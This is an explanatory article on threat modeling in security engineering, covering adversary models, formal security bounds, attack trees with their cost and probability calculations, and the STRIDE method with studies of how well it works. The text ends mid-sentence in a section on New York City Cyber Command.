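# Threat modeling and explicit adversary models in security engineering

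## What a threat model states

In security engineering, a threat model is a statement of what a system protects, from whom, and under which assumptions. The part about "from whom" is the adversary model, which fixes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. "Attacker" and "adversary" are two words for the same party, the one against whom somebody makes a security claim. Software companies write threat models to decide which defenses to build, and cryptographers write them into their theorems. (Writers on AI risk often use the phrase for something else, an account of how a particular harm could come about.)

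In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) complained about vendors who advertised "hacker proof software". He argued that the word "security" means nothing until one can answer questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

### From a slogan to a claim

Two people can agree that *this messaging service is secure* and mean different things. The first step in making the claim precise is to name what the service protects, as in *the service keeps the contents of messages secret*. This claim is much narrower. A server could record who writes to whom, or refuse to deliver any messages, without violating it.

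A threat model for a messaging service states whom messages are kept secret from. In 2018 EFF, a digital-rights group in the United States, declined to recommend a single messaging app to everybody, partly because people fear different attackers. End-to-end encryption, which leaves messages readable only on the users' own devices, keeps out companies and governments, but someone who worries about a spouse with access to the phone may care more about messages that delete themselves. If the attacker is the company, the threat model could state that *the service keeps the contents of messages secret from the company that runs the servers*.

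That still doesn't specify what the company can do. A company that only stores what passes through is a weaker opponent than one that also forges, deletes and replays messages. The claim also rests on an unstated assumption that the members of a group chat are honest, since any of them can pass the messages on. With both gaps filled, the claim is that *the service keeps the contents of messages secret from an attacker who controls the network and the delivery server, provided that the members of the chat, and the service that vouches for their identities, are honest*.

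In April 2025 the IETF, the body that writes the Internet's technical standards, published an architecture for Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a protocol for encrypted group chat. The architecture assumes that the attacker completely controls the network. Even an attacker who has taken over the delivery server should be unable to read messages or insert messages that users' apps would accept. That attacker can still refuse to deliver messages, which the IETF regards as a matter for customer service. A section of the document lists physical attacks on phones as out of scope.

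### The terms

An *asset* is whatever the defender wants to protect, in this case the contents of messages. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) defines a *threat* as any combination of circumstances and parties that might harm an asset. A *vulnerability* is a feature of the system that an attack exploits, such as a design flaw or an unchanged default password. In the textbook's example of a house, the television is an asset, the unlocked back door is a vulnerability, and the threat is a person who would gain from stealing and selling the television.

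A *trust assumption* is something we assume when making the claim, such as that the chat members above are honest or that a cipher is unbroken. Van Oorschot distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A trusted component is one that defenders rely on, whether or not it deserves their reliance. If it fails, every guarantee that depends on it also fails, which makes a long list of trusted components a weakness.

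The *adversary model* has three parts:

- goals: what counts as success for the attacker, for example reading one message
- knowledge: what the attacker knows at the start and can learn along the way
- resources: money, time, computing power, skill and access, including any access an insider has

van Oorschot's own list of attributes is longer and includes the methods the attacker will probably use. Cryptographers usually leave methods out. A claim that covers only listed methods is no help once somebody invents another, whereas a claim that fixes knowledge and resources covers every method within those limits. On knowledge, designers assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works and lacks only the keys, because designs leak and replacing a key costs far less than replacing a design (Kerckhoffs' principle).

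*Encryption* uses a *key*, a string of bits, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. Anyone with the right key can turn it back. The procedure is called a *cipher*. In symmetric encryption, sender and receiver share one secret key. In *public-key encryption*, each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The owner of a key pair can also use the private key to add a *digital signature* to a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the owner signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Public-key encryption fails if the sender has the wrong public key for the receiver, so MLS needs a service to vouch for identities.

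Small differences in an attacker's access can change the claim a lot. In MLS, an attacker who steals the key to a single message can read only that message. An attacker who steals the secret from which a sender's app derives its next keys can read that sender's later messages until the group moves to fresh secrets. The attacker still can't read earlier messages if the app has deleted the old keys. An attacker who controls the whole phone may not need any keys, since apps often keep messages there in readable form.

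### The general form

Cryptographers put all this into one line:

**For every attacker A in class C, Pr[A wins G] ≤ ε.**

*A* is a single attacker, meaning a complete strategy for what to do at each step. *C* is the class of attackers the claim covers, those with the knowledge and resources given in the adversary model. *G* is the game, a set of rules that fixes what the defender does, what the attacker may see and do, and what counts as winning. These rules include the asset, the attacker's goal, and the trust assumptions. For example, if no move in the game lets the attacker bribe a chat member, the claim assumes that members are honest. *Pr* is a probability, taken over the random choice of keys and any random choices the attacker makes. *ε* is the largest chance of success the defender will accept. It is rarely zero, because an attacker can always make a lucky guess.

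Guessing a key makes the simplest example. The defender picks a key of n bits at random, the attacker submits guesses and learns after each one whether it was right, and the attacker wins with a correct guess. Let C contain every attacker who makes at most q guesses and knows nothing else about the key. There are 2ⁿ possible keys, so the best any of them can do is q/2ⁿ, or certainty once q reaches 2ⁿ. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, used a limit of 10¹⁴ guesses as an example for passwords. Here is the attacker's best chance under that limit and under a much looser one:

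| Key length | At most 10¹⁴ guesses | At most 10¹⁹ guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 64 bits | 0.0000054 | 0.54 |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Widening C from the first column to the second breaks the 64-bit key but makes no practical difference to the 128-bit one. Changing ε alone can determine whether a claim is true. Against 10¹⁴ guesses, the claim for the 64-bit key is true at ε = 1 in 100,000 and false at 1 in a million. Changing G can have as large an effect. Suppose a million users each have a 64-bit key, the attacker can test each guess against all of them at once, and one hit is enough to win. Then 10¹⁴ guesses succeed more than 99% of the time, even though the keys and the attacker are the same.

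A longer key does not protect against an attacker who steals it. Herley and van Oorschot make this point about the apparently obvious statement that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. The difference affects outcomes only if there are attackers for whom key length is the obstacle.

For most practical encryption, nobody has proved a bound like this outright. Instead, cryptographers prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. The hardness of that problem is then another assumption.

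### What precision buys

Precise claims can be compared. For the same game, a claim with a larger C or a smaller ε is stronger. When two classes of attacker differ in kind, as in EFF's examples of a government and a spouse, there may be no ranking. In 2014 EFF published a scorecard that rated messaging apps against a list of criteria, but its later series began from the position that an app reasonable for one person could be dangerous for another.

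Security claims with explicit threat models can also be combined. Say an app uses public-key encryption to send a fresh symmetric key and then encrypts the message with that key. If an attacker's chances of breaking the two steps are at most ε₁ and ε₂, and the designer can show that reading the message requires breaking at least one of them, the chance that an attacker reads the message is at most ε₁ + ε₂. This holds only if both claims cover an attacker with all the access the finished app gives away. One mechanism can also help enforce an assumption that another makes. MLS assumes an honest identity service, and the IETF recommends adding a public record of everyone's keys so that users can detect a false one.

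The benefit of a precise claim that most needs defending is that it can be refuted. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because someone may still break into a system with a clean record. So the bare claim "this is insecure" can never be proved wrong. Neither can "you need measure X to be secure", since disproving it would require observing that a system without X is secure. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that the password is secure, because somebody could still guess it. By contrast, a single successful attack on a system with X disproves the claim that X is *enough*.

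Herley worries that security advice can therefore only pile up. Using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others. If people treat it as necessary, a user with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 places of π. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because an absence of attacks can always be explained by a lack of motivation.

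The logic looks right for claims with no deadline and no named attacker, but adding them makes a claim much easier to test. No observation can refute "attackers will guess six-character passwords", but one could refute "attackers will guess at least one in a hundred six-character passwords within a year". Herley goes further and writes that no possible observation can justify dropping a countermeasure. The rule that users must change their passwords regularly is a fair test of that claim. The usual argument for the rule is that it locks out a thief who has the old password. An experiment can check this argument because it contains a small adversary model, an attacker who knows the old password and wants the new one. Herley and van Oorschot cite such an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. An administrator can still reply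 that the rule might help against some other attacker, and Herley is right that no experiment can rule that out. But the experiment badly weakened the main argument for the rule, which is how people usually come to drop a practice.

The general form above is a claim that some defense is enough, so it can be refuted by finding an attacker in C who wins with probability greater than ε. If ε is 10⁻²⁵, one win is enough for practical purposes, but if ε is one in a hundred, one win could be luck, so the tester has to repeat the attack many times.

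Somebody also has to check that a successful attacker belonged to C, the set of attackers the threat model covers. After any break-in, defenders can cheat by claiming that the attacker was outside it. Peter Gutmann mocks this habit in his slides *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling* with the line "Our threat model is whatever our application defends against". His example is DNSSEC, a protocol for authenticating Internet address lookups, whose designers wrote down its requirements a decade after they created it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) follows the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos in proposing that security claims should improve through counterexamples. That seems right, but it only works if the defender fixed C before the counterexample was found.

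### Precise and wrong

A defender can also go wrong by writing a precise threat model that does not match the real system. Van Oorschot calls these mismatches model-reality gaps and traces the major ones to invalid assumptions (often misplaced trust) and attention to the wrong threats.

The textbook's first example is a hotel safe. The guest chooses a code, and the safe locks after three wrong attempts. If the code is four random digits, a thief who guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe, which is a good ε. But someone on the maintenance staff must be able to open the safe for guests who forget their codes, so the money could still be stolen even though the calculation is correct.

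In another example, an engineer disables withdrawals and transfers from online stock-trading accounts to stop thieves from taking money out. A thief then buys a rarely traded stock, breaks into a victim's account, uses the victim's money to bid up the price, and sells at the inflated price. The engineer had wrongly assumed that a thief could profit from an account only by taking money out of it.

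A security proof does not protect against attacks that its model leaves out. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that cryptographers had already proved secure. Real SSH software reported different errors in different ways, which gave attackers information that the model's adversary did not have. By sending small pieces of ciphertext and watching how the receiver reacted, attackers could recover the plaintext bit by bit.

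Other models start out accurate and become outdated. According to van Oorschot, many Internet protocols assume a hostile network between two trustworthy computers, but malware has since made large numbers of computers untrustworthy. Users are an equally weak point. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) describes a campaign against German politicians, officials and journalists who use the encrypted messenger Signal. A profile named "Signal Support" warned them that their accounts were at risk and asked for a code and a PIN, which let the attackers take over the accounts and read incoming messages. By June, the FBI was warning that Russian intelligence hackers were also asking for the backup recovery key, which gives access to the whole message history, according to *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users* (Constantin, 2026). The attackers did not try to break Signal's encryption,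 so a claim that Signal is secure against network attackers could have remained true throughout.

TeleMessage, an Israeli company that sold a modified Signal app for archiving messages, had a simpler problem. Its stated model was fine, but its product did not match it. The documentation promised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47729*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, the company's archiving system held readable copies of the messages, and attackers exploited this in May 2025. Lee (2025) analyzed the app's source code in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage* and concluded that the company could read its customers' chats.

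van Oorschot's advice is to write every assumption down, because people rarely examine the ones they leave implicit. Herley and van Oorschot see the value of a formal proof in similar terms: it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". A hotel guest who has written "the staff are honest" at least knows what to ask about. This does less for the engineer with the trading accounts, whose mistake was to overlook a way of making money. Catching that kind of mistake takes a methodical search through the ways an attacker could reach the goal.

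## Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach one goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top, as the *root*, splits it into subgoals, and keeps splitting until every branch ends in a *leaf*, a concrete action such as bribing a guard. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an *OR node* but all of the branches below an *AND node*.

The choice of root affects which attacks an analyst considers. The engineer who disabled withdrawals from trading accounts was working from the root "take money out of the account". Under the root "profit from someone else's account", taking money out is only one branch, and whoever draws the tree has to look for others.

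Since 1961, engineers have studied how systems fail using *fault trees*, which have the same shape as attack trees. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer) traces the security version to Weiss, who drew a "threat logic tree" in 1991 of ways to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. It finds the first use of the name "attack tree" in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), though people often credit the name to Schneier's article of the following year. Attack trees are still in use, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre includes them in its risk management toolbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

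### A safe and an email program

Schneier's first example is opening a safe. Attackers can pick the lock, cut the safe open, install it badly so that they can open it later, or learn the combination. To learn the combination, they can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop. This is an AND node because the attackers have to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

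The analyst then gives each leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The analyst works upward from the leaves to the root, whose cost is that of the cheapest attack.

In Schneier's illustrative figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, and a bribe now costs $80,000. Attackers can presumably hire thugs to threaten the person for $60,000 instead, so raising the cost of a bribe above $60,000 doesn't make the safe more expensive to open.

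The same logic applies to PGP, a program for encrypting email. In 1999 its users worried about whether to choose 1024-bit or 2048-bit keys for RSA, the public-key cipher it used. Schneier drew a tree with the goal "read a message encrypted with PGP" and found many routes that don't require breaking RSA. An attacker could photograph the screen, guess the passphrase that protects the private key, or install a keyboard sniffer, a program that records the passphrase as the victim types it. If breaking the RSA key costs R and the sniffer attack costs S, the cost at the root is at most the smaller of the two. When S is far below R, a longer key raises R but not the cost at the root.

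This conclusion holds only for attackers who can access the victim's computer or surroundings. An attacker who can only copy messages off the network can't use the sniffer branch, so the strength of the cipher matters again.

### Calculating up the tree

Other quantities need other rules. Most of these come from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022):

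| Quantity | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | minimum | sum |
| Skill needed for the easiest attack | minimum | maximum |
| Time of the fastest attack, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
| Success probability of the likeliest attack | maximum | product |
| Success probability if the attacker tries everything | p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ | p₁p₂ |

*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that most research on such calculations follows Mauw and Oostdijk. They showed that a single pass from the leaves to the root correctly computes any quantity whose AND rule distributes over its OR rule. For cost, this means that a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c). The cheaper of two branches stays cheaper whatever else the attacker must pay for, so the analyst can discard the other.

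The two probability rows describe different attackers. Suppose a thief can get a PIN either by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by intercepting transactions (0.95) and also breaking weak encryption (0.01). The second route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so a thief who picks the better route succeeds with probability 0.07. A thief who tries both succeeds with probability 0.07 + 0.0095 − 0.07 × 0.0095, or about 0.079.

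Both rows assume that the leaves are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the chances at another, but this is often false. In an example in the survey by Kordy and colleagues, an attacker can take over a server through either of two flaws. An attacker is present with probability 0.70 and, if present, exploits the first flaw with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.70. Exploiting the second flaw always gives full control, while exploiting only the first gives it with probability 0.65. The correct probability of a takeover is 0.61. Treating the two exploits as independent gives 0.69, which is too high because both require the same attacker to be present. The usual remedy is a *Bayesian network*, which stores a probability for each event under every combination of its direct causes and therefore requires many more numbers than a tree.

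### Pruning for a particular attacker

An attack tree describes a goal and methods of reaching it, and the analyst adds a profile of the attacker to get an adversary model. Salter and colleagues describe attackers by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and recommend countermeasures only against attacks that fit this profile. In Schneier's examples, organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk jail, whereas bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

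Some limits on the attacker apply to single leaves. If the attacker won't break the law, for example, the analyst deletes every illegal leaf, along with any AND node that needs one. An OR node stays as long as at least one of its branches does. A budget applies to the whole attack, so the analyst has to compare it with the total cost of the steps. An attacker with $100,000 can afford either of two $60,000 steps, but not an attack that needs both.

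Kordy and colleagues also describe models in which a rational attacker weighs several quantities at once. In a simple version, an attack costs c, succeeds with probability p, and leads to a penalty F with probability q. If success brings a gain G, the attack is worth pG − c − qF to the attacker. The analyst removes attacks with negative value. Buldas and Mägi used such a model to evaluate Estonia's online voting system.

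### When branches share a leaf

One action can achieve several subgoals. Suppose an attacker needs both a password and a code that the bank sends to the owner's phone. Stealing the unlocked phone (a) provides both and costs 3. Tricking the owner into revealing the password (b) and persuading the phone company to redirect the codes (c) cost 2 each. The goal is (a OR b) AND (a OR c).

Working upward from the leaves gives each OR node a cost of min(3, 2) = 2, so the AND node costs 4. But the attacker can steal the phone for 3, which satisfies both OR nodes. The calculation misses this because it compares the theft with the alternative at each OR node separately.

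For cost, this error can make the result too high but never too low, because the attack that the calculation selects would work and the only possible mistake is to count the cost of a leaf more than once. A defender who relies on the result may therefore think the system is safer than it is. Skill and parallel time are not affected, because they are combined by taking the maximum, and counting the same value twice does not change the maximum.

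An attack tree with shared leaves is technically a directed acyclic graph. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in such a graph is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true.

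Anyone who could always find the smallest attack in an attack tree could also decide whether a logical formula has a solution, because the formula can be turned into a tree. Each variable x gets two leaves, "x is true" and "x is false", under an OR node, so the attacker must use at least one of them. Each clause of the formula, such as "x is true or y is false", becomes an OR node over the matching leaves, and an AND node at the root joins all the OR nodes. With n variables, every successful attack needs at least n leaves, and an attack with exactly n leaves exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

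A *binary decision diagram* often makes the problem manageable in practice. It is a chart of yes-or-no choices, one for each leaf, in a fixed order. In the phone example, the first choice is whether to do a. If yes, the attacker has succeeded. If no, the attacker must do b and then c, and skipping either one means failure. Success has a remaining cost of 0 and failure has a cost of infinity. At each choice, the algorithm takes the smaller of the cost after skipping the step and the cost after doing it plus the price of the step itself. Starting from the last choice:

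- c: min(∞, 0 + 2) = 2
- b: min(∞, 2 + 2) = 4
- a: min(4, 0 + 3) = 3

Each leaf appears at most once on any path through the chart, so the algorithm never counts it twice. The running time is proportional to the size of the chart, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leaves, as expected for an NP-hard problem. Charts for real attack trees are often small, though. Their size also depends on the order of the choices, and finding the best order is itself NP-hard.

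In *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Budde and Stoelinga (2021) use the same chart to list the cheapest attacks in order, treating costs as distances and finding the shortest routes. The list helps a defender decide what to block. In the phone example, the second-cheapest attack costs 4, so making the phone impossible to steal raises the attacker's cost by only 1.

### Damage, defenses and order

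An attacker who never reaches the root can still do damage. For example, thieves may blow up a cash machine without getting the money. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, therefore assign damage to nodes throughout the tree and look for the most damaging attack at each budget.

Their example is a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, or by forcing a door and placing a bomb that destroys the production robot. The forced door does $10,000 of damage, losing the robot $100,000, and stopping production $200,000. There are eight combinations of the three actions, including doing nothing, but only these are worth paying for:

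| Attack | Cost to attacker | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Forced door and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

This list is the *Pareto front*, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on both cost and damage. Finding it takes care even when no leaves overlap. Placing the bomb costs 3 and does no damage without the forced door, so an algorithm that kept only the unbeaten attacks at each node would discard it and miss the most damaging attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga avoid this by also recording whether each partial attack reaches the current node. The problem is still NP-complete, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit, but their method can be fast in practice. For a tree of attacks on sensors that track giant pandas in a Chinese reserve, with 22 leaves and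 about four million combinations, it took 0.044 seconds, compared with 34 hours for checking every combination.

*Attack–defense trees* add nodes for countermeasures and for the attacker's responses to them. In the example *How to open a locked door?*, a reinforced door counters brute force, while an attacker can bribe a passer-by. *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power* applies the method to tampering with a power meter. It starts from a tree drawn by people in industry and looks for the best strategies for both attacker and defender.

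An ordinary AND node doesn't specify the order of its branches, but order can matter. A pickpocket who hopes to take advantage of a traffic accident has to be walking beside the victim before it happens. A *sequential AND* node requires its branches to succeed from left to right. Because these steps can't overlap, the attack's duration is the sum of theirs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extend the bottom-up method to trees with such nodes, but leave open the problem of finding an efficient general method for trees with both ordered steps and shared leaves.

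### Where the numbers come from

Fast algorithms do not help if the leaf values are guesses. In the panda study, both the costs and the detection ratings came from an earlier paper that scored them from 1 to 5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga converted the detection scores into success probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and estimated damage from the economic value of pandas. They concluded that insider leaks were the most important attack to defend against, since every optimal attack in the probabilistic version included one. They also tried random values, but only to test the method's speed, so the advice about insiders is no more reliable than the original scores.

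Kordy and colleagues cite Brooke and Paige's objection that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events". Brooke and Paige preferred to use trees to work out how a system fails. I would not go quite that far with costs, because some conclusions hold even when the estimates are far off. The advice about PGP requires only the judgment that a sniffer is much cheaper than breaking the key. The advice about the safe is more sensitive to error, because whether to make bribery cost $80,000 or $60,000 depends entirely on the price of thugs.

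### An attacker who changes plan

An attack tree can represent an attacker who replans before starting. For example, when bribery becomes expensive, threats become the cheapest attack. Replanning partway through an attack is harder to represent. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga assume in their probabilistic model that the attacker pays for every step in advance and attempts them all at once. They leave it to future work to model attackers who reallocate their budget during an attack.

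Whether an attacker pays for every step in advance or one step at a time can determine whether an attack looks profitable. Suppose an attack with a prize of $500,000 has two steps. The first costs $1,000 and works one time in ten, and the second costs $100,000 and always works. An attacker who pays for both in advance spends $101,000 for an expected gain of $50,000, so a rational attacker would not try. An attacker who waits to see whether the first step works spends $11,000 on average for the same expected gain, an expected profit of $39,000. An analyst who pruned the tree using the first model would therefore remove a profitable attack. Kordy and colleagues mention a serial version of the rational-attacker model, which puts the steps in order and is the safer choice when attackers can see their results as they go.

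### Missing branches

Shostack points out in *Threat Modeling* (2014) that a tree for a safe may omit pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and then hitting it with a hammer. Nobody knows how many branches a node should have, so analysts can't tell when they have finished.

If the leaf values are right, a root value of $60,000 means that the cheapest way to open the safe costs at most $60,000. It could cost less if the tree is missing a branch. Missing branches are less of a problem for the PGP conclusion, since another cheap way to read the messages would make key length matter even less.

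Analysts can reduce the problem by checking each node for other ways to reach it. Schneier suggests handing the tree to someone else and repeating the process, possibly over several months. Groups are not always good at this work, however. Shostack describes a team that built a large set of trees for attacks on American elections. The team collected threats through brainstorming, reading and original research, but failed to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session, so individuals had to do it.

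Published lists of attacks can also suggest branches. *MATRA* (2026), a method for analyzing AI agents, includes a step for consulting them. Shostack recommends such lists too, along with STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that analysts can check against each part of a system.

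## Listing threats with STRIDE

An analyst who draws an attack tree starts from something an attacker wants. STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, starts from a diagram of the system. Its name comes from the initials of its six threat categories:

- spoofing: posing as another user or program
- tampering: changing data or software without permission
- repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise
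- information disclosure: reading something private
- denial of service: making the system unavailable to its users
- elevation of privilege: gaining powers that the system reserves for others

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the method into four steps: draw the system, match its parts to the categories, look for concrete threats, and write them down. These steps cover the first two of the four questions Shostack uses to organize threat modeling in general: "What are we building?", which leads to the diagram, and "What can go wrong?", which leads to the list of threats. The other two questions are "What are we going to do about it?", which is about choosing defenses, and "Did we do a good enough job?"

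### A newspaper website

Take a small newspaper website. A subscriber sends a password and requests for articles to a web service, which checks the password against a database and sends the articles back. A *data flow diagram* of this site has seven elements:

- one external entity, the subscriber
- one process, the web service
- one data store, the database
- four data flows: requests and articles between subscriber and service, and queries and records between service and database

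The analyst also lists assumptions, which in this example are that the subscriber's connection is unencrypted, the service keeps no logs, and no attacker can reach the private network shared by the service and the database.

Each type of element is open to only some of the six categories:

| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
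| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The newspaper has 2 + 6 + 3 + (4 × 3) = 23 combinations to check. The assumption about the private network removes the two flows between the service and the database, which leaves 17.

For each combination, the analyst works through a checklist. Microsoft's reference book on the method has 12 of them, in the form of trees with generic threats as leaves. The tree for tampering with a data flow, for example, includes an attacker who sits in the middle of an encrypted connection. The analyst crosses this out, because without encryption anyone on the route can simply alter the articles. The final list might include these threats:

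- Subscriber, spoofing: somebody guesses a password and logs in as the subscriber.
- Subscriber, repudiation: a subscriber denies having ordered an annual plan, and the newspaper has no log to prove it.
- Requests, information disclosure: somebody on the same café network reads the password.
- Web service, elevation of privilege: a subscriber exploits a bug to publish articles as an editor.
- Database, denial of service: an attacker registers fake accounts until the disk is full.

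STRIDE doesn't prescribe a format for recording threats. One option is a *misuse case*, a short account of who does what to the system, with notes on how to prevent or detect it. For the café eavesdropper, the note would be to encrypt the connection. If the newspaper does so, the first assumption no longer holds, and the analyst must then consider the attacks on encrypted connections that this assumption had ruled out.

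### Where the attacker comes in

None of the 17 checks specifies who the attacker is. Spying by a bored café customer and spying by a foreign intelligence service both count as information disclosure, though the newspaper may be able to stop only the customer. In the general form of a security claim, STRIDE suggests many games G that an attacker might win but does not specify the class of attackers C.

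Analysts using STRIDE usually describe the attacker through their assumptions. "No attacker can reach the private network" is worded as a fact about the network, but it also limits the attacker's access. It excludes, for example, a dishonest technician and an outsider who has taken over a technician's laptop.

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 640 assumptions from 96 STRIDE models of one system, a service that generates and delivers invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and security experts made five. They used assumptions for many purposes, most often to exclude threats from further analysis.

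Analysts have good reason to exclude threats, since the list grows quickly with the diagram. Scandariato and colleagues counted an average of 214 applicable threats for diagrams averaging 14 elements. But analysts often leave their assumptions implicit or record them in free text. Van Landuyt and Joosen give the example of a designer who worries that users will deny their actions. A designer who adds logs assumes that nobody can alter them, and one who does nothing assumes that users are honest or have no reason to lie. The diagram doesn't show either of these assumptions about the attacker.

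Van Landuyt and Joosen conclude that analysts should supplement data flow diagrams with explicit models of attackers and trust. That seems right. Analysts who use assumptions to rule out attackers already have an adversary model, but nobody can check it for gaps because it is scattered across their notes. The developers of SecureDrop, a system that whistleblowers use to send documents to journalists, do better by publishing their key assumptions for outsiders to criticize.

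### How much the lists miss

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed all or part of a digital newspaper publishing system that had no logins, logs or encryption. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 wrong ones and missed 38.7. In the third year, four teams added login and access controls to the system before analyzing it.

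| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Average elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.3 |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall (share of applicable threats that the team found) | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The rate of 1.8 an hour leaves out the time spent writing up the threats, which would halve it.

One exceptional team found 53 threats and missed two. Without it, average recall in the first two years would have been 0.29. That team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, as in the newspaper example, and reported the most wrong threats, 15. Across the ten teams, though, neither diagram size nor hours spent predicted how many correct threats a team found.

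To count missed threats, two experts first decided which leaves in Microsoft's trees applied to the system. They then counted a leaf as missed if a team's report contained no example of it. This could undercount misses, since a single example of eavesdropping covered every data flow. The count also excluded any threat missing from Microsoft's trees. Reporting such a threat would even have counted against a team, because a threat had to match a leaf to be correct. A recall of 0.36 therefore means that the average team covered about a third of the leaves the experts judged applicable, and the share of all real threats it found is unknown.

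The result is more surprising because the students had the checklist in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threats that the teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most misses. They suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. Denial of service alone had 20 leaves, and teams missed almost three times as many threats in that category as they found. The students didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. They typically rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more.

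An incomplete list can still be useful. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they thought only about how users would prove their identity to the system. Afterwards, they often also wanted the system to prove its identity to users, to prevent scams. There were four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

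### Variants of the method

The newspaper example used STRIDE *per element*. In STRIDE *per interaction*, the analyst instead examines each exchange, such as the subscriber sending a password to the service. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) tested both variants with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs. The per-element teams averaged 5.3 correct threats with a precision of 0.40, and the per-interaction teams averaged 5.9 with a precision of 0.43. The differences in precision and in correct threats per hour were not statistically significant. In the original 2018 experiment, with 110 students, the small differences had favored STRIDE per element.

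Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence but couldn't establish it, so their data don't show whether the variants are equally good. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

A variant named eSTRIDE makes a larger change by having analysts rank the assets before they look for threats, then skip the parts of the diagram that don't affect the important ones. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had one automotive industry team use STRIDE and another use eSTRIDE to analyze a phone app for updating a vehicle's software.

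The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 of them were too vague to assess, such as "The phone can be hacked". The other 12 were correct, and four of those were high-priority. The eSTRIDE team documented 13 threats, all correct. Eight were high-priority, including the four that the STRIDE team had found. With one team per method, the difference could easily come from the people rather than the methods. Still, the case shows that a simple count can mislead, since the longer list had half as many high-priority threats.

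### Threat modeling in New York City

These experiments measure lists of threats, and a better list doesn't necessarily make an organization safer. *The Battle for New York* reports what happened after Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They taught Center of Gravity, a framework from 19th-century military strategy, instead of STRIDE.

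A user of Center of Gravity picks the asset that everything else depends on, works out what it needs to function, and identifies what could take those things away. The user then lists what an attacker would need to do this and writes a defense plan. The framework gives every threat the same motive, exploiting critical vulnerabilities, so it also does little to distinguish between kinds of attackers.

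In 2017, 25 employees, or 37% of the workforce, took an hour-long class and then spent up to an hour applying the framework to their own jobs. Thirty days later, 20 of them said they were using its concepts in their daily work. The city also adopted several of their proposals, with these results by day 120:

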